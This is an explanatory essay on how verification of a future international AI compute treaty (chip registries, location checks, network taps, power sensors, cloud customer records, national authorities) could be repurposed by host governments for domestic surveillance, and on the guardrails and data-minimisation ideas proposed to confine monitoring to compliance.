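# Host-government use of AI treaty monitoring for domestic surveillance

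## How an AI treaty would be monitored and who would handle the data

Under a treaty limiting advanced AI, states would agree to restrict the development or use of the most capable AI systems, for instance by capping the computing power used to train them or by requiring safety tests before release. Each state would want evidence that its rivals were complying, so researchers have proposed verifying where AI chips are, placing sensors in data centers, keeping records of who rents large amounts of computing power, and sending inspectors. A treaty body, either an international organization or a group of states, would do the checking. But the chips, the data centers and the people who use them are all located in some country, the host state, whose government has its own police and intelligence services. That government would have captured the monitoring system if it read the data, repurposed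 the equipment or took control of it for purposes the treaty does not allow.

No such treaty is in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed the engineering behind the proposals and found that the proposals were still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. They include Haydn Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", an analogue of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a "Global Compute Pause Button" from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, which would combine caps on training with a worldwide chip registry.

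Governments are so far discussing smaller measures. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). At a summit in Washington that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). By November the plan had grown to a dialogue on "superintelligence" in Shenzhen, with shared testing methods and a direct alert line (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its G20 presidency in 2027. Its announcement lists four guardrails, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks, but none caps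 computing or mentions chips (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Krasodomski argues that Britain needs both the US and China on board (*How the UK should push for safer AI*, 2026). On November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

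A treaty that sets a verified cap on AI training would need a lot of equipment in data centers, while one that only sets up an alert line between two governments would need none.

### Why the proposals concentrate on chips

Compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models, is easier to police than data, algorithms or finished models. Ansari gives three reasons: outsiders can detect large training runs, which need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity; sellers and governments can withhold advanced chips; and computing operations can be counted. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered tracking other inputs. They concluded that electricity has too many other uses and that stored data and algorithms take up too little space, so accounting for compute would be less intrusive.

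Monitors could look for data centers or for chips. Scher and Thiergart favor chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), mainly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites and because a hidden site may be hard to find. The chip supply chain is also narrow. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories that could make advanced chips as of 2023.

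How far monitoring reaches into ordinary life depends on its size threshold, because a lower threshold covers more companies and universities. Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they note that leaving out smaller users limits the room for government overreach. They suggest that a threshold of hundreds of thousands of chips might be practical. But Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training could let sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each jointly carry out a large run, so a treaty aimed at determined states might have to monitor relatively small data centers. Ansari reports that startups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

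### Who proves what to whom

Baker and colleagues borrow two roles from computer security. A Prover tries to show that it complies, and a Verifier checks whether it does. The Prover may be a company or, under an international agreement, a government that constrains the companies on its territory. The Verifier may be a foreign government's agency or a third party such as a treaty body.

Organizations with large clusters of AI chips would first declare what they own and what they ran on it. The Verifier would then check whether the declarations are true and whether the declared activity follows the rules. It would also look for secret jobs on known clusters and for clusters that nobody reported. A cheating state would target whichever of these four checks it was most likely to evade, so the regime is roughly as effective as its weakest check.

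Baker and colleagues propose that the declarations include model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, training data and usage data, which they define to include users' prompts and the answers they get. All of this would pass through technology that lets a Verifier test the material without reading it. They also count the privacy of people whose data is in AI datasets among the things to protect.

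A scheme with two roles puts a firm and its government on the same side, as the Prover. That simplification makes sense for a negotiator worried about foreign spies, but not for a dissident who rents chips in the host state, because the Prover guarding her data may be the government she has reason to fear.

### Four sources of data

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to coded challenges from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost under $1 million over several years. According to Scher and Thiergart, the weak point is the secret key that a chip uses to sign its replies, because anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Inspectors could instead visit, count the chips and install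 cameras, but the remote check needs no visit and may show no more than a chip's general area.

Inside a data center, a network tap would copy a sample of the data passing between chips or servers, while an analog sensor would record physical signals such as power draw, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. An analyst would use the physical signals to estimate how much work the chips did and compare it with the declared total. Data centers already have a cruder form of this monitoring because they meter their electricity. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other work such as a climate simulation. Software that also uses network and processor readings has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Those tests took place in cooperative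 settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who disguise their work.

A customer registry records who buys large amounts of cloud computing. The provider would verify the customer's identity, owners, key personnel and stated purpose, much as a bank does. Under a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, which Ansari describes, the provider would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at code or data. A customer can evade this by splitting the work among providers. According to one model, someone could in theory have disguised BLOOM's training as 58 smaller jobs. Catching that is difficult unless providers share information, and a shared file on named buyers is more tempting to misuse than any single company's records.

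The remaining source of information is the companies' own staff. Baker and colleagues count between 287 (GPT-4) and 1,254 (Google's Gemini) credited contributors on leading models, and it is hard to keep so many people quiet. They suggest letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the Verifier regularly in person, with anonymous reporting and perhaps rewards. Inspectors could also interview staff on a narrow list of agreed questions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused. A list of who talked to inspectors could also be used against those employees.

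### What works now and what nobody has built

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods into six layers: security features in the chips themselves, network taps, analog sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and spying by national intelligence agencies. They think several layers together would cover one another's gaps and that each could verify compliance by itself, though the second claim depends heavily on the layer being fully built. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. These are the ratings for the mechanisms most relevant to host states.

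| Mechanism | Rating by Ansari |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | Currently deployable |
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for singling out AI work |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks | Near-term in software; requires research for tamper-resistant hardware |
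| Counting operations on the chip | Requires research |
| Confidential proof of what a chip ran | Requires research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Requires research |
| Training runs that start only with several parties' cryptographic approval | Speculative |

These are one author's readings of the published literature, and classified work may be further along. The survey covers hardware but leaves out whistleblowers and interviews. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs ready to implement but their effectiveness unclear.

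This pattern matters for capture because most of the measures a government could start using soon either open existing business records or put people inside buildings, while most of what remains unbuilt is equipment that would check compliance and hide everything else. Baker and colleagues expect the security features in current chips to be hackable, citing Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. An estimate in Ansari is that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough.

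Scher and Thiergart are fairly unconcerned about missing verification technology, because greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for it. That seems right for foreign verification, but a treaty signed soon would therefore depend more on visits and files than on encryption, and a host government could exploit those more easily. Not every crude measurement is a threat. A building's electricity meter reveals almost nothing about a particular person, whereas a customer registry contains names.

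### The path of one record

Suppose a cloud customer runs a chatbot in a commercial data center, where a network tap copies a small sample of the traffic between two servers. No such system is running, so the data's path described below follows the designs that Baker and colleagues outline. The host government's opportunities to use the data for surveillance are inferences from those designs.

A host government could prepare to misuse the monitoring before any data is collected. To reassure the Prover that a tap contains no foreign spying equipment, both sides would vet a simple, public design, and the Prover would scan the devices and oversee their manufacture and assembly. If the host government is the Prover, its engineers would know the device well and handle it before installation, so they might add a second output. Tamper-evident casings and random inspections by the Verifier are meant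 to expose such changes, but nothing in the arrangement stops the government from building a copy for its own use. The host could also gain access through encryption keys. A tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or someone shares the key, and anyone who obtains that key, by agreement or by court order, can read the sample too.

In a design by Yonadav Shavit that Ansari describes, chips periodically save snapshots of a model in training and compute a short fingerprint of each, which they store or send to a server that the Verifier trusts. The fingerprint reveals very little, but the Verifier later re-runs parts of the training to see whether the results match, so someone must keep the underlying material until then. If the data center's operator keeps it, the material is on disks inside the host's jurisdiction.

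The host has a legitimate role in controlling what data is transmitted. Baker and colleagues would let the Prover restrict both how much a device sends and what it sends, in many cases by keeping it off the internet. Limits on what a device sends are hard to enforce without inspecting the data.

The record might go for analysis to a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure. The Verifier would supply and run the machines. The Prover would control the room, supervise the operators, confirm that their screens show only what they should, and check what they take out of the room. These controls would make it difficult for a foreign inspector to steal anything, but a host official in the room would have a much better view of the data. Confidential computing, in which a chip runs an approved program on data hidden from the machine's operator, would limit what the official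 could see if the hardware could be trusted.

Ideally, the final output is a single "pass" or "fail", from which the host government learns almost nothing about the chatbot's users. Measurements will sometimes be ambiguous, and Baker and colleagues would then have the Verifier ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, and finally demand more intrusive measures. Such a request identifies a site or a company and would probably go through the host government.

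### The national authority

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to designate a national authority as its point of contact with the treaty organization. An AI treaty could copy this arrangement, with a domestic agency collecting declarations from firms and passing them on. The arrangement itself would give the host state everything the agency receives, so the state may not need to intercept anything.

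Baker and colleagues examine methods of checking compliance but leave open which organizations should carry them out, so their framework does not settle whether declarations would go through such an agency. A treaty body that discovers a violation needs to know whether a company acted alone or with its government's backing. To help determine this, they suggest requiring the host government to report violations. The host can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own territory sooner than an international Verifier would, so its failure to report one could indicate complicity. This is a sound way to assign blame between states, but it also gives governments a standing, treaty-approved reason to watch their own firms closely.

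A national body that collects the data may well exist before a treaty does. Ansari recommends building in layers, with national regulation at the bottom, agreements between pairs of states above it and a multilateral treaty on top. The technology needed for the top layer is the least mature. Some of the bottom layer is already in place. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and it relies on the developers' own figures. A 2023 US executive order required reports from developers and cloud providers until a new order revoked it in January 2025.

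How much harm a monitoring authority could do depends largely on what data it holds. Baker and colleagues treat declarations of ownership as less sensitive than declarations of use. An agency that knows only how many chips a company has, and where, can do less harm than one that also holds customer names, and far less than one with access to prompts. Collecting, keeping and sharing only what a compliance check needs is usually called data minimization.

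### Reading, redirecting and controlling

Capture can take three forms, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about the others.

A host government can leave the monitoring system running as the treaty intended and still use the data for other purposes. Police might search a customer registry for a journalist's name, or a ministry might pass a company's declarations to its competitor. Because this requires only access to the data, it is the easiest form of misuse to carry out and the hardest for outsiders to notice.

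Redirecting means changing what the system looks for. A government could take software that distinguishes training runs from other work and retrain it on new examples to detect another activity it dislikes. An official could lower the reporting threshold until it covers small customers, or add a question about political clients to a staff interview. The host would need authority over the rules or the software, and the change might leave traces that a treaty body could find.

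Control over access to chips is different because it lets the host act on firms directly, and the host may need no information about what they do. The danger comes from mechanisms that enforce as well as monitor, such as offline licensing, in which a chip slows or stops unless it periodically receives a new signed licence. Ansari cites a version that cuts an unlicensed chip to 1 percent of its normal performance. Whoever can withhold the licence can put a company out of business, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

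## The case that monitoring would become a surveillance tool

Some critics think that any system able to police AI worldwide would also be used to police people. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the US think tank R Street, Thierer (2023) argued that tracking the world's computers could bring "highly repressive state controls on communications, individual movement and other activities", and might not prevent the disasters its supporters fear. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) wrote that enforcing proposed safety rules for the most capable models would require "global surveillance of all computers", as well as bombing data centers. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against a moratorium on AI research, argues that the global governance needed to enforce a moratorium would "unacceptably increase the risk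 of permanent global tyranny".

These writers had different dangers in mind. Thierer was attacking the idea of a global regulator, and Howard was mostly worried that a few AI companies would gain power over everyone else, including governments. Neither was writing about a host state that turns treaty equipment on its own citizens. Still, their objections, together with some admissions by supporters of monitoring, add up to a case about host states. It rests on five claims:

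1. Checking compliance takes detailed, continuous data about computing.
2. The data and the devices that collect it are on the host state's territory.
3. Extending a working system to new targets costs little.
4. An authoritarian government has reasons to extend it.
5. The people it harms cannot find out or object.

If all five are true, a treaty would give a repressive government a surveillance system that other countries helped design and an international obligation to cite whenever anyone complained.

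### What monitors would need to know

Much of the evidence that monitoring would be intrusive comes from its supporters. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which sets out the "pause button" proposal, takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as its model. The agency inspects declared nuclear sites, monitors them continuously with cameras and motion detectors, and keeps accounts of nuclear material from production through storage and use. Monitoring data centers this way would raise a privacy risk that monitoring uranium does not, because a data center may be processing people's private messages.

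Scher and Thiergart accept that monitoring could infringe privacy rights, for example if it had to cover consumer hardware. They call re-running part of a customer's work "quite invasive" and consider security cameras much less so. They think monitors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers if things go well, but that monitoring will more likely have to cover much more computing over time. They also think the risks from dangerous AI will probably outweigh the drawbacks of monitoring in most cases. They may be right about that, but they give citizens who worry about surveillance little idea of how far the intrusion would go.

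*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contains the fullest list of risks given by supporters. The paper, written by 19 people from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argues that governments can use control over computing to make AI safer, but warns that the same control can "entrench authoritarian regimes."

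Sastry and colleagues list privacy first among their concerns. People now use computers for their health, politics and social lives, so almost any record of computing may reveal something private. Reports from cloud providers about their customers could expose individuals as well as companies. Citing Thierer and Howard, Sastry and colleagues call it reasonable to worry about civil liberties here, but they note that most of their proposals target companies that develop models, not consumers.

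Monitoring also raises a concern about leaks. AI companies restrict some details of their models to a handful of employees, and cloud providers say little about where their data centers are or how they run them. Each additional official who receives this information could lose or sell it. This is mainly a commercial and military concern, because a dissident's own government may receive the monitoring records without a leak.

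Sastry and colleagues also fear the concentration of power. Attackers could hijack remote off-switches and would be drawn to large stores of monitoring records, and companies might influence the regulator to serve their own interests. More fundamentally, they write, centralized power has often led to the suppression of dissent. They propose guardrails against these risks, such as exempting small-scale computing, rather than abandoning the idea.

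Critics have little need to argue about location, since a record would pass within the host state's reach at almost every step.

### How monitoring could spread

AI makes it cheaper to use whatever a monitoring system collects. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labor of maintaining large-scale surveillance, and notes that surveillance is also expanding outside authoritarian countries. A government that once needed many clerks to go through customer records could use software instead.

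Monitoring might also spread without anyone deciding to abuse it. Sastry and colleagues consider requiring cloud providers to check the identity of very large customers. They write that a skeptic might expect even a high threshold to cover a sizable part of the AI industry eventually, because ordinary companies keep using more computing power. The registry would then contain many more names without any change to the rule.

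The argument that treaty monitoring is easy to extend to domestic surveillance is much stronger for records, which an official can search for a new name in seconds, than for simple sensors such as power meters.

Thierer adds that monitoring could do harm even if no one meant to misuse it. Useful and dangerous research look much alike, so monitors would have to follow scientists' work closely to tell them apart, and scientists afraid of losing trade secrets might drop useful projects. He also thinks global surveillance would be unworkable, since no system could cover every place where risky work might happen and rogue states would ignore the rules. Such a system could still be dangerous, because a government might be able to use it to find dissidents even if it missed violations by a determined state.

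### Bostrom's panopticon

Much of this debate goes back to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn no black ball, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, devastation will at some point become extremely likely unless states become far better at stopping individuals from causing it and at cooperating with one another.

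In Bostrom's main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A few people would use such a bomb whatever the punishment, and nobody can remove glass and metal from the world. States could survive only by watching everyone closely enough to intercept an attack in preparation. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI analyzes the recordings in real time, and officers send police or a drone when something looks suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP.

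Bostrom warns that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on people who now find refuge in anonymity. People might also become more guarded even if nobody punished them. Keeping the system on standby would still be risky, even if its builders never intended to use it, a danger Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism." He quotes a 2013 warning by Sanchez that an architecture of surveillance would be "difficult to dismantle, and prove too potent a tool of control" in the wrong hands.

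Bostrom nevertheless gives reasons the risk might be worth taking. A government would need years to build such a system, while a black ball might give only days or hours of warning. A careful project begun in calm times might also preempt a worse one begun in a panic, and so reduce the risk of totalitarianism. Designers could require approval from several independent parties for any use, and could limit each official to the information the task requires. He suggests there may be no fundamental barrier to such a design, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

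Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on surveillance, so Thierer overstates Bostrom's position when he writes that Bostrom "suggests it is worth the sacrifice to save humanity". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (Tabarrok, 2022), a critique that Thierer quotes, made a similar error. When a reader objected, Tabarrok conceded that his language had been sloppy and that Bostrom offers one reason in favor of surveillance, to be weighed against others.

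The panopticon is also a poor comparison for an AI treaty. In Bostrom's argument, it is needed to stop weapons that anyone can make from materials found everywhere, whereas the proposed treaties focus on rare chips in large buildings. The comparison is fair only if people can build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

### Would monitoring have to reach every computer?

Howard argues that a rule covering only data centers would fail, so governments would have to monitor personal computers as well. The graphics processors that train AI models are, he writes, the same hardware that people use to play computer games, and in 2023 more of the world's computing capacity was in use for games than for AI. Gamers could install a small program and train a model together, much as volunteers have lent their computers to scientific projects. Howard quotes Shavit, who designed the snapshot scheme for verifying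 training, as saying that policing citizens' own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", but replies that Shavit's rules cannot work without it.

This is the weakest point in the surveillance argument. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reports broad agreement among participants that a pause would ban only the most advanced models, such as those trained with more computing than GPT-4, while smaller models would stay legal or face a regulator. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a model across huge numbers of scattered gaming chips was technically infeasible at the time, though nothing fundamental ruled it out. Startups have since trained models across continents, but those models were far smaller than the leading ones.

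Whether Howard is right depends largely on the treaty's purpose. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year, while the computing needed for the most capable models rises. A treaty meant to slow down the leading developers could therefore limit monitoring to the largest data centers. A treaty meant to permanently prevent anyone from reaching a fixed level of ability would have to keep lowering its threshold until it covered small companies and finally homes. The warnings of tyranny are much more convincing against a permanent ban than against a pause of a few years. Defenders of a pause have replied that voters and governments would abandon it before they accepted surveillance on that scale. This seems plausible for democracies but offers little comfort to people whose government already wants the surveillance.

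A few dozen data centers can hold the conversations of a very large population, so monitoring only a few buildings could still expose many people. The declarations that Baker and colleagues propose would include users' prompts. Even if Howard is wrong that monitors must watch every computer, a host government could learn a great deal from the computers they do watch.

### Whether anyone could object

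Citizens can't challenge surveillance they don't know about. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, by Barez, Friend and colleagues, describes India's Central Monitoring System, which lets the government tap communications without going through the telephone or internet company. Nobody outside the government can then tell a customer that officials have read her data. The paper also reports that oversight bodies could not inspect the raw data under British and French interception laws. Legislators learned of secret risk scoring, including a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and a US one for rating air travelers, only after leaks.

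None of these systems monitors a treaty, but an AI treaty could easily have the same problem. Its records would contain trade secrets and perhaps military ones, which would give a government a defensible reason to keep them from courts and journalists. The treaty body might not help, since its staff would be looking for hidden training runs and would have no particular reason to notice a police search of a customer registry.

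Negotiators also cannot assume that a host will stay as it was when it signed, and a monitoring system may well outlast the government that promised to use it properly. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic, many of which are or were democracies.

### Opponents of monitoring and advocates of guardrails

Some critics would oppose monitoring under any safeguards, including better encryption, because they object to anyone having the power to decide who may compute. The investor Peter Thiel, in a podcast interview transcribed in *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, said that global compute governance "sounds even worse" to him than the dangers it is supposed to prevent. *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) objects to the chip tracking, surveillance built into hardware and off-switches in a plan by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis for halting dangerous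 AI work, which it calls an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap".

Thierer also rejects a global regulator, but he favors informal international norms and constant talks between governments. He accepts that strict precautions may be necessary for killer robots and for automated policing with facial recognition.

Other writers share the fear and want safeguards. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, does not discuss treaty monitoring but warns that the pursuit of perfect safety "will cost us our liberty". It acknowledges that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and real terrorists when the US National Security Agency expanded its surveillance, but argues that neither threat justified the loss of freedom. The essay calls for investment in safeguards, evidence that they work, and checks and balances that keep any company, government or AI from taking charge.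 A treaty could in principle meet those conditions, so whether such critics would oppose it may depend largely on its design.

Howard would regulate what people do with AI instead of how they develop it, and would require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. This would avoid worldwide monitoring of chips, but it raises a different privacy problem. Inspectors could in theory check a cap on training by counting chips and operations, while enforcing a rule about use requires evidence of what a particular person did with a model. Howard would rely mostly on liability after harm has occurred, which keeps the intrusion small but is unlikely to satisfy anyone who thinks the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from.

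## The case that monitoring can be confined to compliance

Researchers who design verification methods share many of these fears, but they think a treaty could regulate the training of leading AI models, which ordinary people never do. This training takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, so the rules could apply to the few organizations with that much equipment and exempt everyone else's computers. These researchers also think monitors can learn whether an organization complies without learning much else about it. This second claim needs a separate argument, because even a treaty that covers very few buildings could let monitors learn a great deal about what happens inside them.

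### How few computers a treaty could cover

Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centers made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced, and fewer than 1 in 400,000 of all chips. The rest went into products such as phones, cars and washing machines. Large AI clusters are also easy to tell apart from other computers. The 2023 US executive order applied its data center rules only to clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, had very fast links between chips and sat in a single data center. That is roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the performance figures Sastry and colleagues use.

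The 2022 shares are out of date. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since then, which compounds to more than a hundredfold in four years. Some of that growth came from faster chips, but even if it had all come from more chips, and production of other chips had stayed flat, AI chips would still be only about 1 in 3,400 of all chips. Their share of high-end chips, though, could have risen well above 1 percent.

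So a treaty could leave nearly all chips unmonitored. But that would not protect what people send to a chatbot, because Baker and colleagues include the mass deployment of leading models in their scope, as well as training.

A size limit is also harder to apply when monitors look for unreported clusters. A company with 200 chips might never have to report its work, but monitors might still want to know where those chips are in case they belong to a larger hidden network. A chip registry could record the chips' location without recording what they do.

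### Five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose that governments:

1. exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing;
2. adopt privacy-preserving practices and technologies;
3. control computing only where the risk justifies acting in advance;
4. revisit the controlled technologies and thresholds often;
5. attach substantive and procedural safeguards to every control.

One proposal to protect privacy would limit identity checks to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud computing, so that someone who only uses a chatbot running on that hardware would never appear in the records.

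The third guardrail limits the purposes of monitoring. Governments usually penalize harm after it happens, and Sastry and colleagues would make an exception for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims. This standard would exclude tax evasion and illegal downloads, ordinary offenses that might tempt police to ask for the data.

They would have regulators review thresholds at least once a year and loosen those that have become too strict, for instance because a controlled chip is now on open sale. These reviews would also give a government a regular opportunity to tighten thresholds.

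The fifth guardrail would legally limit what information regulators may request and from whom. It also includes public consultation, whistleblower protections, internal inspectors, judicial review and public reports. A repressive host could weaken this guardrail more easily than the others, because it would appoint the inspectors and perhaps the judges. Negotiators could write the limits into the treaty, so that loosening them would require other members' consent. Limits on collection are stronger still, because police can't obtain names that a registry never recorded.

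Baker and colleagues acknowledge that unrestrained verification could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralize power. They propose limiting verification to large-scale computing and keeping models, data and code confidential. But they define confidentiality as protection from unauthorized access, especially theft. A host government with a warrant is authorized under its own law, so a system could meet their definition and still give that government access to the confidential material.

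### What to collect and who may use it

Data minimization involves separate choices about what monitors measure, how finely they measure it, how long they keep the results, who receives them and what the recipients may do with them. Being strict about one doesn't make up for being lax about another.

Suppose a treaty caps the computing used in a single training run. A monthly total of chip-hours for a whole data center would reveal almost nothing about a particular person. A breakdown by customer and hour could show when a newspaper began processing a large batch of documents. Deleting the breakdown after a month would at least keep it from a government that takes power later. A rule about permitted uses is the weakest protection, because it relies on the host to keep a promise once it has the data.

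Coarser data makes cheating easier, though. Monitors who see only a monthly total can't distinguish one forbidden training run from many small legitimate jobs. Baker and colleagues say that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule, because monitors must identify which models, data and code an organization used before they can test them. Checking a simple cap on operations would seem to require less information, but even a modest rule may require detailed records to be kept somewhere.

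Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a scheme for slowing AI development in which companies would record much more than they disclose. Each company would log all the work on its chips but publish only the share of computing that goes to each broad purpose. In one example, research on new capabilities takes 66 percent of computing without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. Those percentages would reveal nothing about any user. The internal log, however, would identify the user behind each job, in the paper's illustration by customers' account codes and what appear to be employees' usernames. It would record the length of customers' requests but not their content. A host government that demanded the log would still learn which accounts were active and how heavily they used the service.

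Andrew Trask and colleagues offered a more general approach in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), a paper that Sastry and colleagues cite. They start from what they call the copy problem: once someone has a copy of a piece of information, the sender can no longer control how that person uses it. Structured transparency means arranging an exchange so that the recipient learns the agreed answer and as little else as possible. It has five components:

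- **Input privacy:** a party can process data without being able to read it.
- **Output privacy:** the recipient cannot work backward from the result to the data behind it.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check that the data is genuine.
- **Output verification:** the recipient can check that the calculation was the agreed one.
- **Flow governance:** everyone with a stake in the data has assurance that it will serve only the agreed uses.

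Sastry and colleagues think reliable pass-or-fail checks could greatly reduce the potential for surveillance. Input privacy would give little protection against a host government, however, if the company kept readable originals on its disks, because the police could ask the company for them. Flow governance would help more against attempts to redirect the system. If any change to the calculation needed the treaty body's approval, the host couldn't secretly make the equipment look for something else.

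### Why thresholds tend to fall

The main objection to the narrow-scope argument is that a threshold set high today may not stay high. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 28 months and a hundredfold in less than five years. The estimate is uncertain, and a tenfold fall could take from 1.5 to 3.5 years. A treaty meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach would have to lower its threshold at the same pace.

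In December 2026, Kaplan published some of Anthropic's internal data on its models' progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations in training. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that some of these models advanced the frontier and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

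The 10^26 threshold matters because US regulators had used it to identify the most advanced models. Anthropic had called it a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thinks this change may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects to the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He estimated that leading models use roughly 10^27, a hundred times as many, and warned of costs for smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). In October he had said that a draft bill with the same threshold would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).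 Anthropic's disclosure weakens his first point, since many capable models are within a factor of ten of the proposed threshold, but his concern that the rule would eventually cover many more companies is harder to dismiss.

Any count of the developers above each threshold would be guesswork, because AI companies usually keep their training figures secret and outsiders have overestimated Anthropic's. The cost of a training run gives a rough idea of who could cross each threshold. The estimates below assume, as Sastry and colleagues did in 2024, that H100 chips run at 30 percent of their peak speed and rent for $5.60 an hour.

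| Threshold (operations) | Chips needed for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | about 43,000 | about $520 million |
| 10^25 (tenfold lower) | about 4,300 | about $52 million |
| 10^24 (hundredfold lower) | about 430 | about $5 million |

After a tenfold cut, the rule would still cover only organizations able to spend tens of millions of dollars on one model, and a covered run would still use thousands of chips, as in the scope Baker and colleagues set. After a hundredfold cut, it would reach well-funded startups and perhaps some university consortia. Newer chips each do more work, so fewer would be needed today in every row. The narrow-scope argument therefore seems to hold after one tenfold cut but probably not after two, unless the rule has a second test, such as a developer's revenue, to exclude small firms.

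### How researchers answer the objection

Sastry and colleagues reply that a treaty concerned only with the most capable models can keep a high threshold, as long as more computing continues to make models more capable. Anthropic's figures somewhat weaken this reply, because better algorithms accounted for so much of the gain.

The extent of the strain is disputed. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, the opening post called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying computing, because dangerous work might soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the statement covers most Claude models and not necessarily the strongest. He guessed that matching Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 operations, even with the latest improvements. A third concluded that a pause on AI development couldn't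 last as long as its planners had assumed. A shorter pause would be an alternative to ever wider monitoring.

Sastry and colleagues lean toward accepting that controls on computing will become less effective over time. They think such controls may influence when and to whom an ability spreads, but not whether it spreads, so society should use the delay to build defenses with the powerful computers it can still govern. This is the most consistent way to keep monitoring narrow, because it leaves small computers unwatched even after they become capable of something dangerous. But governments would find that restraint difficult, and might abandon it after a serious attack. Kembery would instead shift attention toward algorithms, information security and privacy-preserving oversight of decentralized computing. That oversight would extend to some of the scattered machines that would go unmonitored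 under the narrow approach.

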